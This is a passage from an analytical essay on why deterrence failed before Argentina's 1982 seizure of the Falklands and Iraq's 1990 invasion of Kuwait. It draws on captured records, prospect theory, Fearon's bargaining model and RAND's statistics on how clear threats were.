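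Captured Iraqi records provide a stronger objection. *Conspiring Bastards* (Brands and Palkki, 2012) found that the argument needed revision. It describes Saddam's view of the United States as "consistently and virulently hostile" (quoted in the thesis *Saddam Hussein and the US Origins of the First Gulf War*). It argues that he believed the United States, Israel and Kuwait were plotting against him, and so would never have trusted a hint from Glaspie that he could invade safely. Glaspie came to a similar view, saying that Saddam thought her government "irredeemably hostile", which made it very hard to persuade him of anything (quoted by the Washington Institute).

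Al-Marashi reviewed the study and agreed that there had been no green light. He thought Saddam had probably called the meeting to test the American reaction. He criticised Brands and Palkki for using the term "conspiracy theory" loosely, and for describing Saddam sometimes as a rational man with good reasons for suspicion and sometimes as a deluded one. American officials really had supported Kurdish rebels against Iraq and sold arms to Iran. Al-Marashi preferred to call Saddam's outlook a framework for interpreting threats, and suggested that Saddam also talked of a plot to explain those threats to Iraqis, including members of his own regime.

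The disagreement matters because different American conduct might have reduced Saddam's suspicions over time if they came from what the United States had done, but probably not if he was deluded. If he was partly performing for his colleagues, the tapes are weaker evidence of what he privately expected the Americans to do.

Wolfe-Hunnicutt (2019) raised a more basic difficulty in a review of a later article by Carl Forsberg, which also cited Saddam's distrust as evidence against the green-light thesis. Saddam's remark about "conspiring bastards" dates from 1985, after an Israeli air raid on Tunisia, and he was accepting American help against Iran in the same period. Saddam said on tape that dealing with the Americans was different from trusting them. Wolfe-Hunnicutt called Forsberg's evidence of unchanging distrust tenuous and noted that it didn't show how Saddam expected the United States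 to respond in 1990. He suggested that Saddam may not have known what to expect, because the Americans themselves didn't know how they would respond.

Wolfe-Hunnicutt's objection shows that the argument from distrust is incomplete, because a leader can believe that a foreign power hates him and also that it won't fight. Brands and Palkki show that Saddam is very unlikely to have taken Glaspie's words as friendly permission. But he could still have taken her mildness, together with Tutwiler's and Kelly's statements, as a sign that an enemy lacked the will to stop him.

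### Weakness or deceit

Saddam's words to Glaspie show how he interpreted the firm signals. He told her that America's statement that it would now protect its friends could "only mean prejudice against Iraq". He complained that the statements and manoeuvres had encouraged Kuwait and the UAE to ignore Iraq's rights. When she told him that Bush wanted better relations, he replied that events were moving the other way. MERIP suggested a few months later that Iraqi leaders may have seen American friendliness as camouflage for a military build-up. This was a guess, but it fits these remarks and the records that came to light after 2003.

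A vague signal can therefore fail in two ways. A leader may think it weak and conclude that the defender won't fight, which in the earlier model lowers p, the expected chance of resistance. Or he may think it deceitful and conclude that the defender is preparing to harm him whatever he does, which lowers S, the value of waiting.

A warning meant to convince a leader that he will meet resistance can also make him more afraid of waiting, and reassurance meant to ease that fear can make him expect less resistance. Take the earlier figures, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, and a leader who loses nothing by waiting. He attacks if he puts the chance of effective resistance below 25 percent. Suppose he puts it at 20 percent and a stern warning doubles it to 40. That should deter him if he still expects to lose nothing by waiting. If the warning also convinces him that the defender means to destroy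 him, so that he now expects to lose 10 by waiting, the threshold rises to 50 percent and he attacks. Friendly words might remove his fear and bring the threshold back to 25 percent, but if he takes them for weakness and lowers his estimate to 20 percent again, he still attacks.

Washington needed to name Kuwait and show that it would fight for it to correct an impression of weakness, ideally by stationing forces there, though Kuwait didn't want them. Friendly letters couldn't correct an impression of deceit, because a plotter would have sent them too. Washington needed to do something a plotter would not do, and it might have pressed Kuwait to settle with Iraq. Mazarr and colleagues find that it didn't press hard, because it expected a bluff or a small seizure. Kuwait's promise in Geneva to cut oil production was a poor substitute, since Kuwait had broken a similar promise two weeks before.

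## How each attacker expected to get away with it

Galtieri and Saddam each planned to finish the seizure before anyone could stop it, and expected that nobody would accept the losses needed to reverse it. Neither planned to beat the stronger power in a long war. Strategists call this kind of seizure a fait accompli, French for "accomplished fact."

### How a fait accompli works

The attacker moves before the defender can send reinforcements. It keeps bloodshed low, because dead soldiers would make the defender more likely to fight, or at least presents a finished occupation. The defender then has to choose between accepting the loss and starting a larger war. The attacker then offers talks, which give the defender a way to accept most of the loss without quite admitting it.

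The plan depends mainly on that choice. The seizure changes who would have to start the war, from the attacker to the defender. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on expansion through a series of small seizures, quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote that the former defender ends up "carrying the burden of having to initiate the risks of a further confrontation". Deterrence has failed, and the defender now faces the harder task of compellence, which here means making the attacker withdraw.

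States seldom gain territory by threatening war unless a rival hands it over. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) summarises a study by the political scientist Dan Altman, who counted 112 seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016 and found that states overwhelmingly preferred them to coercion. One likely reason is that a threat works only if the other government publicly gives up land it still holds, and it gives that government time to send troops, while a seizure works if the government does nothing. The count doesn't show how often attackers kept what they took, and Argentina and Iraq both lost the territory they had seized within seven months.

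In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) describes a crisis as a contest between a challenger looking for gains it can simply take and a defender setting red lines, or stated limits, to stop it. Red lines with grey areas are especially vulnerable, because the challenger can take something the defender never quite said it would fight for. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), Altman adds that a defender who can deter an all-out attack can't necessarily deter a fait accompli. He thinks tripwires are often the best remedy, though the marines at Port Stanley were a poor one because Argentina could capture them alive.

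The attacker also has to decide how much to take. A smaller seizure gains less but is less likely to start a war. In the earlier model, suppose again that a war is worth −30 to the leader and waiting is worth 0. Seizing a whole territory is worth 10 if it succeeds, but there is a 40 percent chance of effective resistance. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so the leader holds back. Seizing part of the territory is worth only 4, but the chance of resistance is 10 percent. The expected value is then 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 30 = 0.6, which is slightly better than waiting.

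This may help explain a change in how attackers take territory since the Second World War. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which introduces his book *Taking Territory*, attackers before 1945 often started a war and then occupied large territories, while more recent attackers have more often seized a small region and then tried to avoid a war. Argentina's plan fits the newer pattern, but Iraq took a whole country.

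### Argentina's plan to occupy and negotiate

The junta intended to land, withdraw most of its troops, and negotiate with Britain while a small garrison held the islands. McClure calls this a "touch and go" operation. He relies on later statements by Costa Méndez, Anaya and General Mario Menéndez, whom the junta appointed governor. All three said that the aim was a stronger position in the talks. They had good reason to deny wanting a war after losing it, but the joint staff's planning supports their account. The staff left its study of a British counter-attack until last, and left it unfinished, which suggests that the junta did not expect to fight.

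The junta thought it had precedents. Freedman (1989), in *The South Atlantic Crisis of 1982*, reports that the junta noted India's 1961 seizure of Goa, a Portuguese colony. Other governments at first condemned the seizure but then accepted it. Argentines were also interested in the idea that military action could force a neglected issue onto the diplomatic agenda, as many believed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had done by attacking Israel in October 1973.

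Neither Goa nor Egypt was much of a guide to the Falklands. Portugal had no realistic way to retake Goa from India, but Britain still had two aircraft carriers it could send to retake the islands. Egypt got negotiations only after fighting a war with heavy losses.

According to Freedman, Argentina's leaders later confirmed that they had assumed Britain would not respond. He thinks the date of the invasion also shows this, since they didn't try to pick a time when Britain would find it hard to respond. Besides the British signals described earlier, McClure lists budget limits that forced the Royal Navy to save fuel, which made an 8,000-mile voyage seem unlikely. He also argues that the junta should have reconsidered after Britain sent marines to South Georgia over a few scrap workers. The deployment was a reasonable warning of Britain's resolve, but the junta treated it as a reason to hurry.

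The junta also hoped that Washington would stay neutral and, in Freedman's words, "would not be too cross". The Reagan administration regarded Galtieri's government as an acceptable kind of military dictatorship, and the two were working together to support right-wing governments in Central America. The junta was partly right for about four weeks, because Secretary of State Alexander Haig spent April trying to mediate. On 29 April he reported that he had failed, blamed Argentina, and announced that the United States would lean towards Britain.

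Freedman suggests that Argentina might have done better with gradual economic and diplomatic pressure, which would have put Britain in a difficult position without provoking a major military response. The junta rejected this because it feared a slow campaign would push Britain to cooperate with Chile. His suggestion is plausible, since Argentina had already occupied Southern Thule for more than five years without punishment. But gradual pressure would also have given Britain time to reinforce the Falklands, which the junta feared most.

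### Why the junta couldn't hand the islands back

The junta could bargain only if it was able to give something up. On 6 April, according to McClure, about 250,000 people filled the Plaza de Mayo, the main square in Buenos Aires, to celebrate. Exiled guerrillas offered to come home and fight, although they faced the death penalty in Argentina.

Many in the crowds chanted for the Malvinas but against the military government, so the junta could expect to lose their goodwill if it gave up the islands. McClure argues that a withdrawal would also have lost it the support of the wealthy families who were its last reliable allies, and would have hurt it about as much as losing a war. Galtieri made matters worse by using the crowds to bargain. Freedman notes that Galtieri exposed Haig to mass demonstrations to show how little room he had to compromise.

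That may have been a sensible way to get better terms from Britain, but it made it harder to win Argentine support for any terms Britain might accept. The junta had planned to end its military occupation in exchange for progress on sovereignty. Within a week, most Argentines saw the occupation itself as the victory, and the junta could no longer withdraw without appearing to surrender.

### Part of Kuwait, or all of it

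Tariq Aziz later said that Iraq first planned to take only Kuwait's northern islands and a strip along the border. This would have given Iraq better access to the Gulf and control of the disputed oilfield. Aziz said Saddam decided late in the planning to take the whole country because he thought the Americans would retaliate either way.

If that was true, the switch made sense, because a large seizure is always worth more than a small one when the chance and severity of retaliation are the same for both. If the chance is 20 percent and the other figures from the example above stay the same, the partial seizure is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 30 = −2.8 on average, and the full one is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

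Saddam's belief in a plot made the assumption easy to accept. An enemy that already meant to attack Iraq would not care much how much of Kuwait Iraq took. In a 1996 interview that Woods quotes, Aziz said Iraq's leaders had started to see an American conspiracy by the end of June 1990, and had then begun thinking about how to react to "the future aggressors on Iraq".

The assumption was probably wrong, since Schwarzkopf and other senior Americans were ready to tolerate a small seizure. Iraq might well have kept the islands and the strip. Saddam still had one good reason to reject the smaller plan. It would have left the emir in power and free to invite American troops into the rest of Kuwait.

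It is less clear that the switch came late. Woods reproduces an Iraqi aerial photograph of military targets in Kuwait City, taken on 11 July. On 20 July Hamdani, the Republican Guard brigade commander, learned that his men would lead an armoured dash of about 160 kilometres to the beaches south of the capital. He had expected at most to recover some territory along the border, and he recalled asking in astonishment whether they were really going to occupy a neighbouring country. On 24 July, Iraqi military intelligence gave the Republican Guard details of the embassies and communications centres in Kuwait. By the end of the month it had also supplied a list of the country's ministers and senior officers.

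An army that meant to stop near the border would have had little use for most of this, so the plan to take all of Kuwait existed at least 13 days before the invasion. Saddam could have kept both plans open and chosen between them at the last minute, which would make Aziz's account roughly correct. But Aziz also had a motive to describe the conquest as a late response to American hostility, because that made it look less premeditated.

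Iraq's occupation of Kuwait was not complete enough to be a fait accompli. The emir escaped to Saudi Arabia, so Kuwait still had a recognised government that could ask for help. Iraq set up a puppet government, but within a week Saddam told his ministers that the leadership had decided on "full merger". After that he couldn't offer to return even part of Kuwait without giving away what he had just declared Iraqi soil. Like the Argentine junta, he had lost his room to bargain, though by his own decree rather than because of the crowds.

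### What Saddam expected and what he misjudged

Saddam did expect some American response. On 25 July, the day he met Glaspie, Iraqi military intelligence assessed the chance of foreign intervention. According to Woods, it noted that the United States had declared it would intervene to help Kuwait, which was much firmer than anything Washington had said. The evidence comes from a summary the agency wrote in 2001, when it had reason to advertise its foresight, but it agrees with Aziz's claim that Iraq expected retaliation.

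In April 1990 Saddam had also talked at length about war with the United States to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. He admitted that the Americans had many aircraft and Iraq had few, and promised to bomb their naval bases in the Gulf. He was performing for guests and a camera, but his remarks still make it hard to believe that he had never considered an American attack.

Saddam misjudged what kind of response he would face. The United States eventually sent more than 500,000 troops, and its air campaign surprised the Iraqis. In March 1991 Saddam asked his commanders which history book described "a preparatory bombardment for one month and a half". He had fought Iran for eight years, mostly on the ground. Woods and Mark Stout argue in *Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* that he seemed to expect another war of that type, in which Iraqi soldiers could inflict losses on the enemy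 at every advance.

That expectation mattered because he thought Americans wouldn't accept heavy losses. In a speech in Amman in February 1990, he said the United States had left Lebanon "immediately when some Marines were killed" and had since shown "signs of fatigue". A truck bomb in Beirut had killed 241 American servicemen in October 1983, and American forces withdrew a few months later. But the United States had much less at stake in Lebanon than in the Gulf, where it cared about the oil supply. It had also fought for years in Vietnam, where about 58,000 of its troops died.

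Saddam still held this view in January 1991, when he sent troops to raid Khafji, a Saudi border town. He told his commanders that the coalition was less determined than Iran had been and would collapse if Iraq confronted it. The war never really tested this belief. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for weeks before it advanced, and lost so few soldiers that nobody learned how many deaths the American public would have accepted. But Saddam clearly overestimated his ability to inflict casualties.

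Saddam was also wrong about the Arab world. He had told Arafat that when ordinary Arabs saw "a real stance, not just words", they would fight the Americans everywhere. King Fahd of Saudi Arabia had signed a non-aggression pact with him in March 1989. But within a week of the invasion Fahd let American troops into his country, and Egypt and Syria later joined the coalition. This was probably Saddam's worst mistake, because the United States could not have assembled the coalition's army without Saudi ports and airfields. The size of the seizure mattered too, because taking all of Kuwait put Saddam's best divisions on the Saudi border, and Fahd had to consider whether he would be next.

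### The advice that reached them

Better advice might have corrected some of these beliefs, but both leaderships had made it hard to get. In Argentina the main obstacle was secrecy. The junta consulted few diplomats and left out even its ambassador in London, who was well placed to judge how Parliament would react. The commanders couldn't make up for this from their own experience, because their forces had mostly fought guerrillas at home.

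The junta also had poor information. Freedman finds that the intelligence behind the decision of 26 March came largely from collections of British press comment, much of it speculative. Newspapers had reported that the warships exercising off Gibraltar could be heading south, and the Argentine foreign ministry became convinced that they were. The ships had not set out, but the junta hurried to take the islands before they could arrive. It also assumed that Britain would send nothing once the islands had fallen.

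Saddam was just as secretive. General Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, later said that the invasion "came as a surprise to me". According to the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents*, Saddam told his leadership council about the invasion only four hours before troops crossed the border.

When Saddam asked his ministers for their views a few days after the invasion, they competed to praise him. In the recording that Woods quotes, the agriculture minister called the conquest a miracle and urged him to "keep going without boundaries". The higher education minister offered to look for legal justifications and suggested studying how France had absorbed Alsace-Lorraine after the First World War. None of the ministers quoted asked what the United States would do. Because Saddam had already acted, their silence is better evidence of how his government worked than of what they privately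 thought.

*Saddam's Perceptions and Misperceptions* attributes many of Saddam's errors to motivated bias, meaning that he saw what he wanted to see and built a system that encouraged subordinates to agree with him. The best examples date from after the 1991 war. In 1995 Hamdani told a military conference that the Americans could destroy any large army Iraq built. Saddam answered that if this were true, the officers in the room would all be dead. The air force, which had been about to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996, instead forecast that it would grow stronger. Hamdani said that "everyone started lying" around 1996 and 1997.

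These stories aren't evidence of what Saddam heard in July 1990, and Hamdani's dates suggest that Saddam's officers were more candid then. But they were certainly already afraid of him. Senior officers knew the story of a health minister who had given Saddam an honest opinion during the war with Iran, and whose wife later received his dismembered body. Even so, the intelligence assessment of 25 July raised the possibility of American intervention, if the later summary is accurate. An officer could probably say this safely because Saddam already believed that the Americans were hostile, but telling him that Iraq would lose would have been much more dangerous.

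In October 1994, when Saddam planned to invade Kuwait again, some Republican Guard commanders cautiously warned him that they could not defeat the Americans. He replied that they were thinking about numbers when this was a "spiritual battle", and he advised the most outspoken of them not to read so much. By then those commanders had seen the American army fight. Before they had, in July 1990, even a brave adviser might have been wrong about how the war would go.

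## Gambling, desperation or miscalculation: what made these leaders take the risk

A leader who attacks a stronger power may like taking risks, may think that waiting would be worse, or may underestimate the defender. These cases look the same from outside, but the attack inequality set out earlier, (1 − p)G − pC > S, helps to tell them apart.

Take the usual figures, a gain (G) of 10 and a loss (C) of 30, and suppose that the true chance of effective resistance (p) is 40 percent. Attacking is then worth −6 on average, so a leader who knows the odds and loses nothing by waiting (S = 0) should hold back. He might still attack for any of these reasons:

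- He accepts all the figures but enjoys the chance of a big win. This taste for risk isn't a term in the inequality. It changes how he compares the two sides.
- He agrees that p is 40 percent but expects to lose 10 by waiting, and −6 is better than −10.
- He is content to wait but puts p at 20 percent, which makes attacking look worth 2. He could make a similar mistake by underestimating C.

Correcting his estimate would stop him only if he had made a mistake. The gambler and the desperate leader already know the odds.

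### A taste for risk

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares a truly risk-acceptant leader to a compulsive gambler, who would keep accepting bets that could be expected to destroy his regime and state. Fearon doubts many leaders have been like this, though he allows that Hitler may have been.

Saddam's temperament can't explain why he took a large risk in August 1990, because he took such risks on some occasions and avoided them on others. He started two disastrous wars in ten years, but he also backed down when he had to. In 1975, when he was vice-president, Iraq gave in to Iran's demands over the Shatt al-Arab, the waterway between the two countries. After the 1991 war he accepted a no-fly zone over southern Iraq, as RAND's *Coercing Saddam Hussein* (1998) points out. His biographers, whom Schneider quotes, say that he weighed his options carefully before nationalising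 Iraq's oil in 1972 and then moved fast.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains how the same person can be cautious at one time and reckless at another. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Each additional dollar lost also hurts less than the one before. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) observed that going from a $100 loss to a $200 loss feels worse than losing another $100 on top of an already large loss. Someone who faces a certain loss may therefore risk a larger one for a chance of losing nothing.

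Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated that people value a loss at

v = −2.25 × (loss)^0.88

A sure loss of 10 has a value of about −17.1 to the person, and a loss of 20 has a value of −31.4. A 52 percent chance of losing 20 is therefore worth 0.52 × −31.4, or about −16.3. Because losing 20 is less than twice as bad as losing 10, the person takes the gamble, even though its average loss of 10.4 is larger than the sure loss.

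The 2.25 doesn't affect this choice because it multiplies both options. The exponent makes the person prefer the gamble, but its effect is modest, since they would refuse if the chance of losing 20 rose above 54 percent. The example also leaves out people's tendency to give middling and high probabilities too little weight. When Tversky and Kahneman included this tendency, a sure loss of $100 was as unpleasant as a 64 percent chance of losing $200.

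Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts on a computer. When the gamble carried at least an even chance of loss, the students took it in 87 percent of their choices. When it carried at least an even chance of gain, they took the sure amount in 88 percent. Students who took more risks in one kind of problem did not generally take more in the others, and Tversky and Kahneman concluded that risk-seeking was not a general trait. This is another reason to doubt that some leaders are simply gamblers.

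Applying the same function to the invasion figures, with gains valued at (gain)^0.88, gives the highest chance of effective resistance at which a leader would still attack:

| Situation | Comparing averages | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs nothing | 25% | 14% |
| Waiting costs 10 | 50% | 47% |
| Waiting costs 10, and the leader already counts the territory as his own | 50% | 54% |

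A comfortable leader is more cautious than the simple model predicts because he gives so much weight to the possible loss of 30. Once waiting also means a loss, the highest chance of failure he will accept more than triples. In the last row, success only gives the leader back what he thinks he already owned, so he scores it as 0, failure as −40 and waiting as −20. Since he can at best break even, he takes gambles that are worse on average than waiting.

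The last row may describe the Argentine commanders, who regarded the islands as stolen property. But a historian who already knows that a leader attacked can always choose a reference point that makes the attack look natural, and Tversky and Kahneman admit that no formal theory says how people choose one. The 2.25 is also uncertain. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports later estimates as low as 1.31, which would raise the 14 percent in the first row to about 22. The experiments also involved students choosing between sums of a few hundred dollars, which may be a poor guide to how a junta decides to go to war.

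Even if prospect theory holds for leaders, it adds less to the explanation than its reputation suggests. Making waiting worse for the leader raises the threshold by 25 points when the leader compares averages and by 33 under prospect theory. Switching between the two methods changes it by at most 11. Most of the extra willingness to attack therefore comes from the bad status quo, which would also push a leader who compares averages towards war. Faris (2025), in *Tailoring Deterrence*, gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders expected American pressure to ruin the country with or without a war. They knew attacking Pearl Harbor was very dangerous but thought it the more honourable choice.

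### Needing to act and believing it will work

Desperation may also lead to miscalculation. Richard Ned Lebow, who argued that both governments in the Falklands dispute believed what they needed to believe, worked with another political scientist, Janice Gross Stein, to develop this idea into a general theory of what they call motivated error. In their account, a leader sees that an attack might bring disaster but also expects disaster if he holds back, perhaps because he would lose power or because the military balance is moving against him. He looks for a safer course and finds none. To escape the strain, he settles on the attack and starts to exaggerate its chances of success, play down the harm it could bring and ignore warnings. His subordinates notice what he wants to hear and report it to him.

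In the model, a fall in S then lowers the leader's estimate of p, so the leader may explain away even a clear threat from the defender.

Stein's work on Egypt shows that desperation can also lead to an attack without much self-deception about the enemy. In 1969 Egypt began a war of attrition against Israel along the Suez Canal. Its leaders were under great pressure at home to recover Sinai, which Israel had captured two years earlier, and they persuaded themselves that Israel would put up with steady casualties without escalating. Instead, Israel bombed targets deep inside Egypt. In 1973 the pressure was at least as strong, but Egypt's leaders expected a major Israeli response and heavy losses. They attacked anyway, with a plan for a limited war that took account of their weakness.

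Lebow and Stein based their theory mainly on ten cases in which deterrence failed. These cases can show that frightened leaders deceive themselves, but not how many equally frightened leaders see the danger and hold back.

The timing of a leader's belief helps distinguish a motivated error from an honest one. If he became more optimistic about the enemy only after he felt he had to act, and without learning anything new, need probably caused the optimism. The evidence on the junta is mixed. In late March 1982 the commanders believed both that Britain was rushing warships to the islands and that it would send nothing once the islands had fallen. Both beliefs favoured an immediate invasion, which is suspicious. But they don't quite contradict each other, because reinforcing a garrison is much easier than retaking islands 8,000 miles away. The belief that Britain would not fight also predated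 the crisis, and years of British behaviour had encouraged it. The need to act didn't create that belief, though it probably made the commanders less willing to question it.

Saddam fits the theory less well than his reputation for surrounding himself with flatterers would suggest. He seems to have expected American retaliation, but he wrongly thought Iraq could outlast it. He was calling the Americans weak months before he decided to invade. He was already short of money by then, so the timing doesn't rule out wishful thinking, but the American withdrawal from Lebanon had given him some real evidence for his view.

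### The incrementalist and the conqueror

A government facing such a leader can't read his private papers. *Thinking About Opponent Behavior in Crisis and Conflict* (Davis and Arquilla, 1991), a RAND study, recommended that governments use at least two models of him throughout a crisis instead of a single best guess. *Extended Deterrence, Compellence and the "Old World Order"* (Arquilla and Davis, 1992) describes two such models. In one, he is a cautious incrementalist who may be ruthless but takes small gains when they look safe. In the other, he is a conqueror with a large goal who accepts more risk to reach it.

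The two can reach opposite conclusions about the same plan. *Decision Modeling as an Aid to Strategic Planning and Crisis Action* (Davis, 1997) describes a method in which a leader rates the likely, best and worst outcomes of each option from very bad (−2) to very good (+2) and takes a weighted average. Suppose he rates an invasion's likely outcome as good (+1), its best as very good (+2) and its worst as very bad (−2). If he gives the worst outcome three times the weight of each of the others, the average is (1 + 2 − 6)/5 = −0.6, which rounds to bad. If he triples the weight of the best outcome instead, the average is (1 + 6 − 2)/5 = 1, or good.

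Davis models Saddam in two ways, as an incrementalist and as a conqueror. In late July 1990, the incrementalist rates the conquest of Kuwait as very bad, while the conqueror rates it as very good. The conqueror recognizes the dangers, but he thinks that the United States is unlikely to defend Kuwait directly and that the Saudis will probably refuse to let American troops in. If the Saudis do admit the troops, he expects them to tire of the American presence. He also expects economic sanctions to last only about six months.

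Davis concedes that he and his colleagues started this work after the invasion, when it was easy to build a model that explained it. He gives more weight to their later, correct prediction that Saddam would not withdraw from Kuwait as part of a compromise. But when two models make opposite predictions, one of them will usually be right. The models are more useful as a precaution, because the American intelligence agencies' best estimate before the invasion resembled the incrementalist model, and with a second model, officials would have had to consider what to do if that estimate was wrong. Arquilla and Davis find a similar mistake in 1935, when Britain thought Mussolini was an incrementalist and Hitler was the man with great ambitions. Mussolini was the one trying to build an empire at the time, and he invaded Ethiopia.

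The conqueror is less helpful for explaining why Saddam invaded, because he combines all the explanations. He wants the prize very much, which raises G. He thinks his enemies are deliberately squeezing him, which lowers S. He expects a weak response, which lowers p and C, and he is also more willing to take risks. Even if Saddam resembled him in every respect, we wouldn't know which of these mattered.

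Arquilla and Davis left Argentina out of their study because its leadership was more bureaucratic. For the same reason, it is hard to describe the junta as a single gambler. Three commanders had to agree, and they had come to support the plan in different ways, so there is no reason to think they shared one attitude to risk. Davis lists deciding alone among the things that make leaders bolder, since nobody challenges their assumptions. A committee should be less prone to this, but the junta kept out most of the people who could have challenged it. It may even have taken a risk that no member would have chosen alone, if objecting would have damaged one man's career while all three would have shared the blame for a defeat. The surviving minutes are not enough to establish whether this happened.

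### War between rational states

Fearon asks why two governments that calculate correctly would ever fight. War destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand on something like the result they expect. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of the whole sum. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. An explanation of a war therefore has to show both why the attacker expected to gain and why the two sides didn't find a bargain.

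One of Fearon's two main answers is private information. Each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and has reason to exaggerate them to get a better deal. In his model, a defender's announcement that it will fight changes nothing, because a defender that wouldn't fight would say the same. Even a rational attacker that can't tell which kind of defender it faces will often choose a seizure that carries some risk of war.

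This explains quite well why the talks between Iraq and Kuwait failed. On 31 July Iraq asked for $10 billion, and Kuwait would surely have paid that to avoid losing the whole country. But Saddam would have made the same threats and moved troops to the border even if he had only wanted money, so Kuwait and most friendly governments thought he was bluffing.

Fearon's explanation fits the defenders less well, because it assumes that a defender knows what it will do and has trouble convincing others. British ministers had not decided to retake the islands when the Argentines landed, and American officials had hardly considered that Iraq might take all of Kuwait. An attacker could still be rationally uncertain about what they would do, but neither government had made a decision that franker diplomacy could have revealed.

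Fearon's other answer is a commitment problem, in which both sides would like a bargain but one of them would later have a reason to break it. In his example, the prize is worth $100, fighting costs the challenger $20, and the defender is about to send reinforcements that will cut the challenger's chance of winning from 50 percent to 10. Fighting is worth $30 to the challenger today, but next year it will be worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −$10. The defender might promise to pay $40 next year to avoid a war now. But once the reinforcements arrive, the challenger will no longer gain by fighting, so the defender will have no need to pay. The challenger can foresee this and attacks today because, in Fearon's words, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" later.

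The junta's position in late March was much like this. Britain had no convincing way to promise that it would negotiate seriously about sovereignty once warships and more marines had reached the islands. Kuwait had a similar problem with Saddam. He could have taken the $10 billion and then demanded more, and he had just seen Kuwait break a promise about oil production.

States might also fight over something they can't divide, and sovereignty over the Falklands might seem to be an example. Fearon doubts this happens often, because governments can usually add payments or share control, and he blames domestic politics when they don't. Leaseback would have separated sovereignty from administration, but the islanders and Parliament stopped it. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems too.

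Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while other people suffer for it, though he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. That is a serious omission for these two cases, because neither the junta nor Saddam answered to voters, and many of those killed were conscripts.

### What the evidence supports

If a leader was gambling, their private records should show that they thought the odds were poor and the status quo tolerable. The records of a desperate leader should show a realistic view of the odds and a fear of waiting. Those of a leader who miscalculated should show that they underestimated the defender and were later surprised. The surviving Argentine and Iraqi records contain little evidence of gambling.

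Miscalculation was the main reason Argentina's leaders took the risk. Suppose the commanders put p at 5 percent, in line with the testimony that officials had thought a massive British counter-attack almost impossible. Attacking then looks worth 10 − 40 × 0.05 = 8, so even a government with no troubles would have attacked. Davis adds that leaders often treat a risk that seems small enough as zero, which may be why the junta's staff never finished studying a counter-attack. The junta had earlier planned to wait, presumably because it valued waiting at more than 8 as long as it could still invade later. By late March it no longer expected to have that option. The status quo was getting worse for the commanders, but they were not desperate in the way Japan's leaders had been, because they already thought an attack was fairly safe.

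Saddam probably needed both a bad status quo and a mistake to attack. Suppose he put the chance of serious American resistance at 60 percent. With a realistic C of 30, attacking was worth 4 − 18 = −14, so he would have held back even if he expected to lose 10 by waiting. If he put C at only 10, attacking was worth 4 − 6 = −2, which was worse than a comfortable peace but better than losing 10. The figures are invented, but they fit a leader who expected the Americans to retaliate, badly underestimated what they could do, and believed his enemies would ruin him if he waited.

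Another test is whether a leader backs down when events correct his estimate. The junta knew within days that a British fleet was coming, and by January 1991 Saddam faced more than 500,000 American troops, but neither withdrew. Schneider suggests five possible reasons in Saddam's case. Three are mistakes: he may have thought the coalition was bluffing, refused to face unpleasant possibilities, or failed to grasp how badly outmatched his army was. The other two are that he might have lost power if he retreated and that he couldn't do without Kuwait's oil money.

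The test is weaker than it looks, because once each leader had seized the territory, he could back down only by publicly giving it up. A threat that failed to make him leave might still have stopped him from invading.

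## Would clearer threats have worked?

Many accounts of both invasions conclude that the defender should have said plainly, and in good time, that it would fight. Britain didn't say so before the landing, and in July 1990 American officials undercut most of their own warnings. But even a plain threat can fail if the attacker thinks he can bear the penalty or expects to suffer it whatever he does.

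### The case for clarity

RAND's 2018 study offers the best statistical support for this lesson. Mazarr and colleagues collected 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States used military or economic pressure to deter territorial aggression. For each case they judged how clear Washington had been, both about what it wanted to prevent and about what it would do in response. Four cases were still going on. The other 35 came out like this:

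| How clear the United States was | Deterrence held | Deterrence failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 19 | 0 |
| Somewhat clear | 4 | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 1 | 5 |

Clarity seems to have worked even against determined opponents. Mazarr and colleagues rated the aggressor as highly motivated in ten of the 24 successes, and in eight of those ten the United States had been clear. But in four of the 11 failures, the opponent expected an American response. Three of those four involved only political pressure and sanctions.

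James Baker, the US secretary of state in 1990, said afterwards that strong warnings could "absolutely" have prevented the occupation of Kuwait. His claim is more believable because it was awkward for someone who would have helped give those warnings. But he had no special knowledge of what Saddam had been thinking.

Saddam gave similar testimony after his capture in 2003, telling the Americans that he would not have attacked Kuwait if he had realised how much force they would use. Mazarr and colleagues are wary of this claim because it contradicts what senior Iraqi officials said soon after the war. They prefer the narrower conclusion that Saddam would not have occupied Kuwait if he had known the consequences.

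Saddam was talking about how much force the Americans would use, though, not whether they would fight. On the figures that seemed to fit him earlier, waiting was worth −10 and attacking looked worth −2, because he expected to lose only 10 if the Americans resisted. If they had convinced him that they would certainly fight, but he still thought he could withstand the response, attacking would have been worth −10, the same as waiting. If he had instead had a realistic idea of the loss, he would have been deterred even with some doubt that the Americans would fight.

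A public promise to defend Kuwait would mostly have corrected the first belief, about American will. Even the army that faced Saddam in January 1991 didn't change the second belief, so a speech or a letter in July 1990 probably wouldn't have either.

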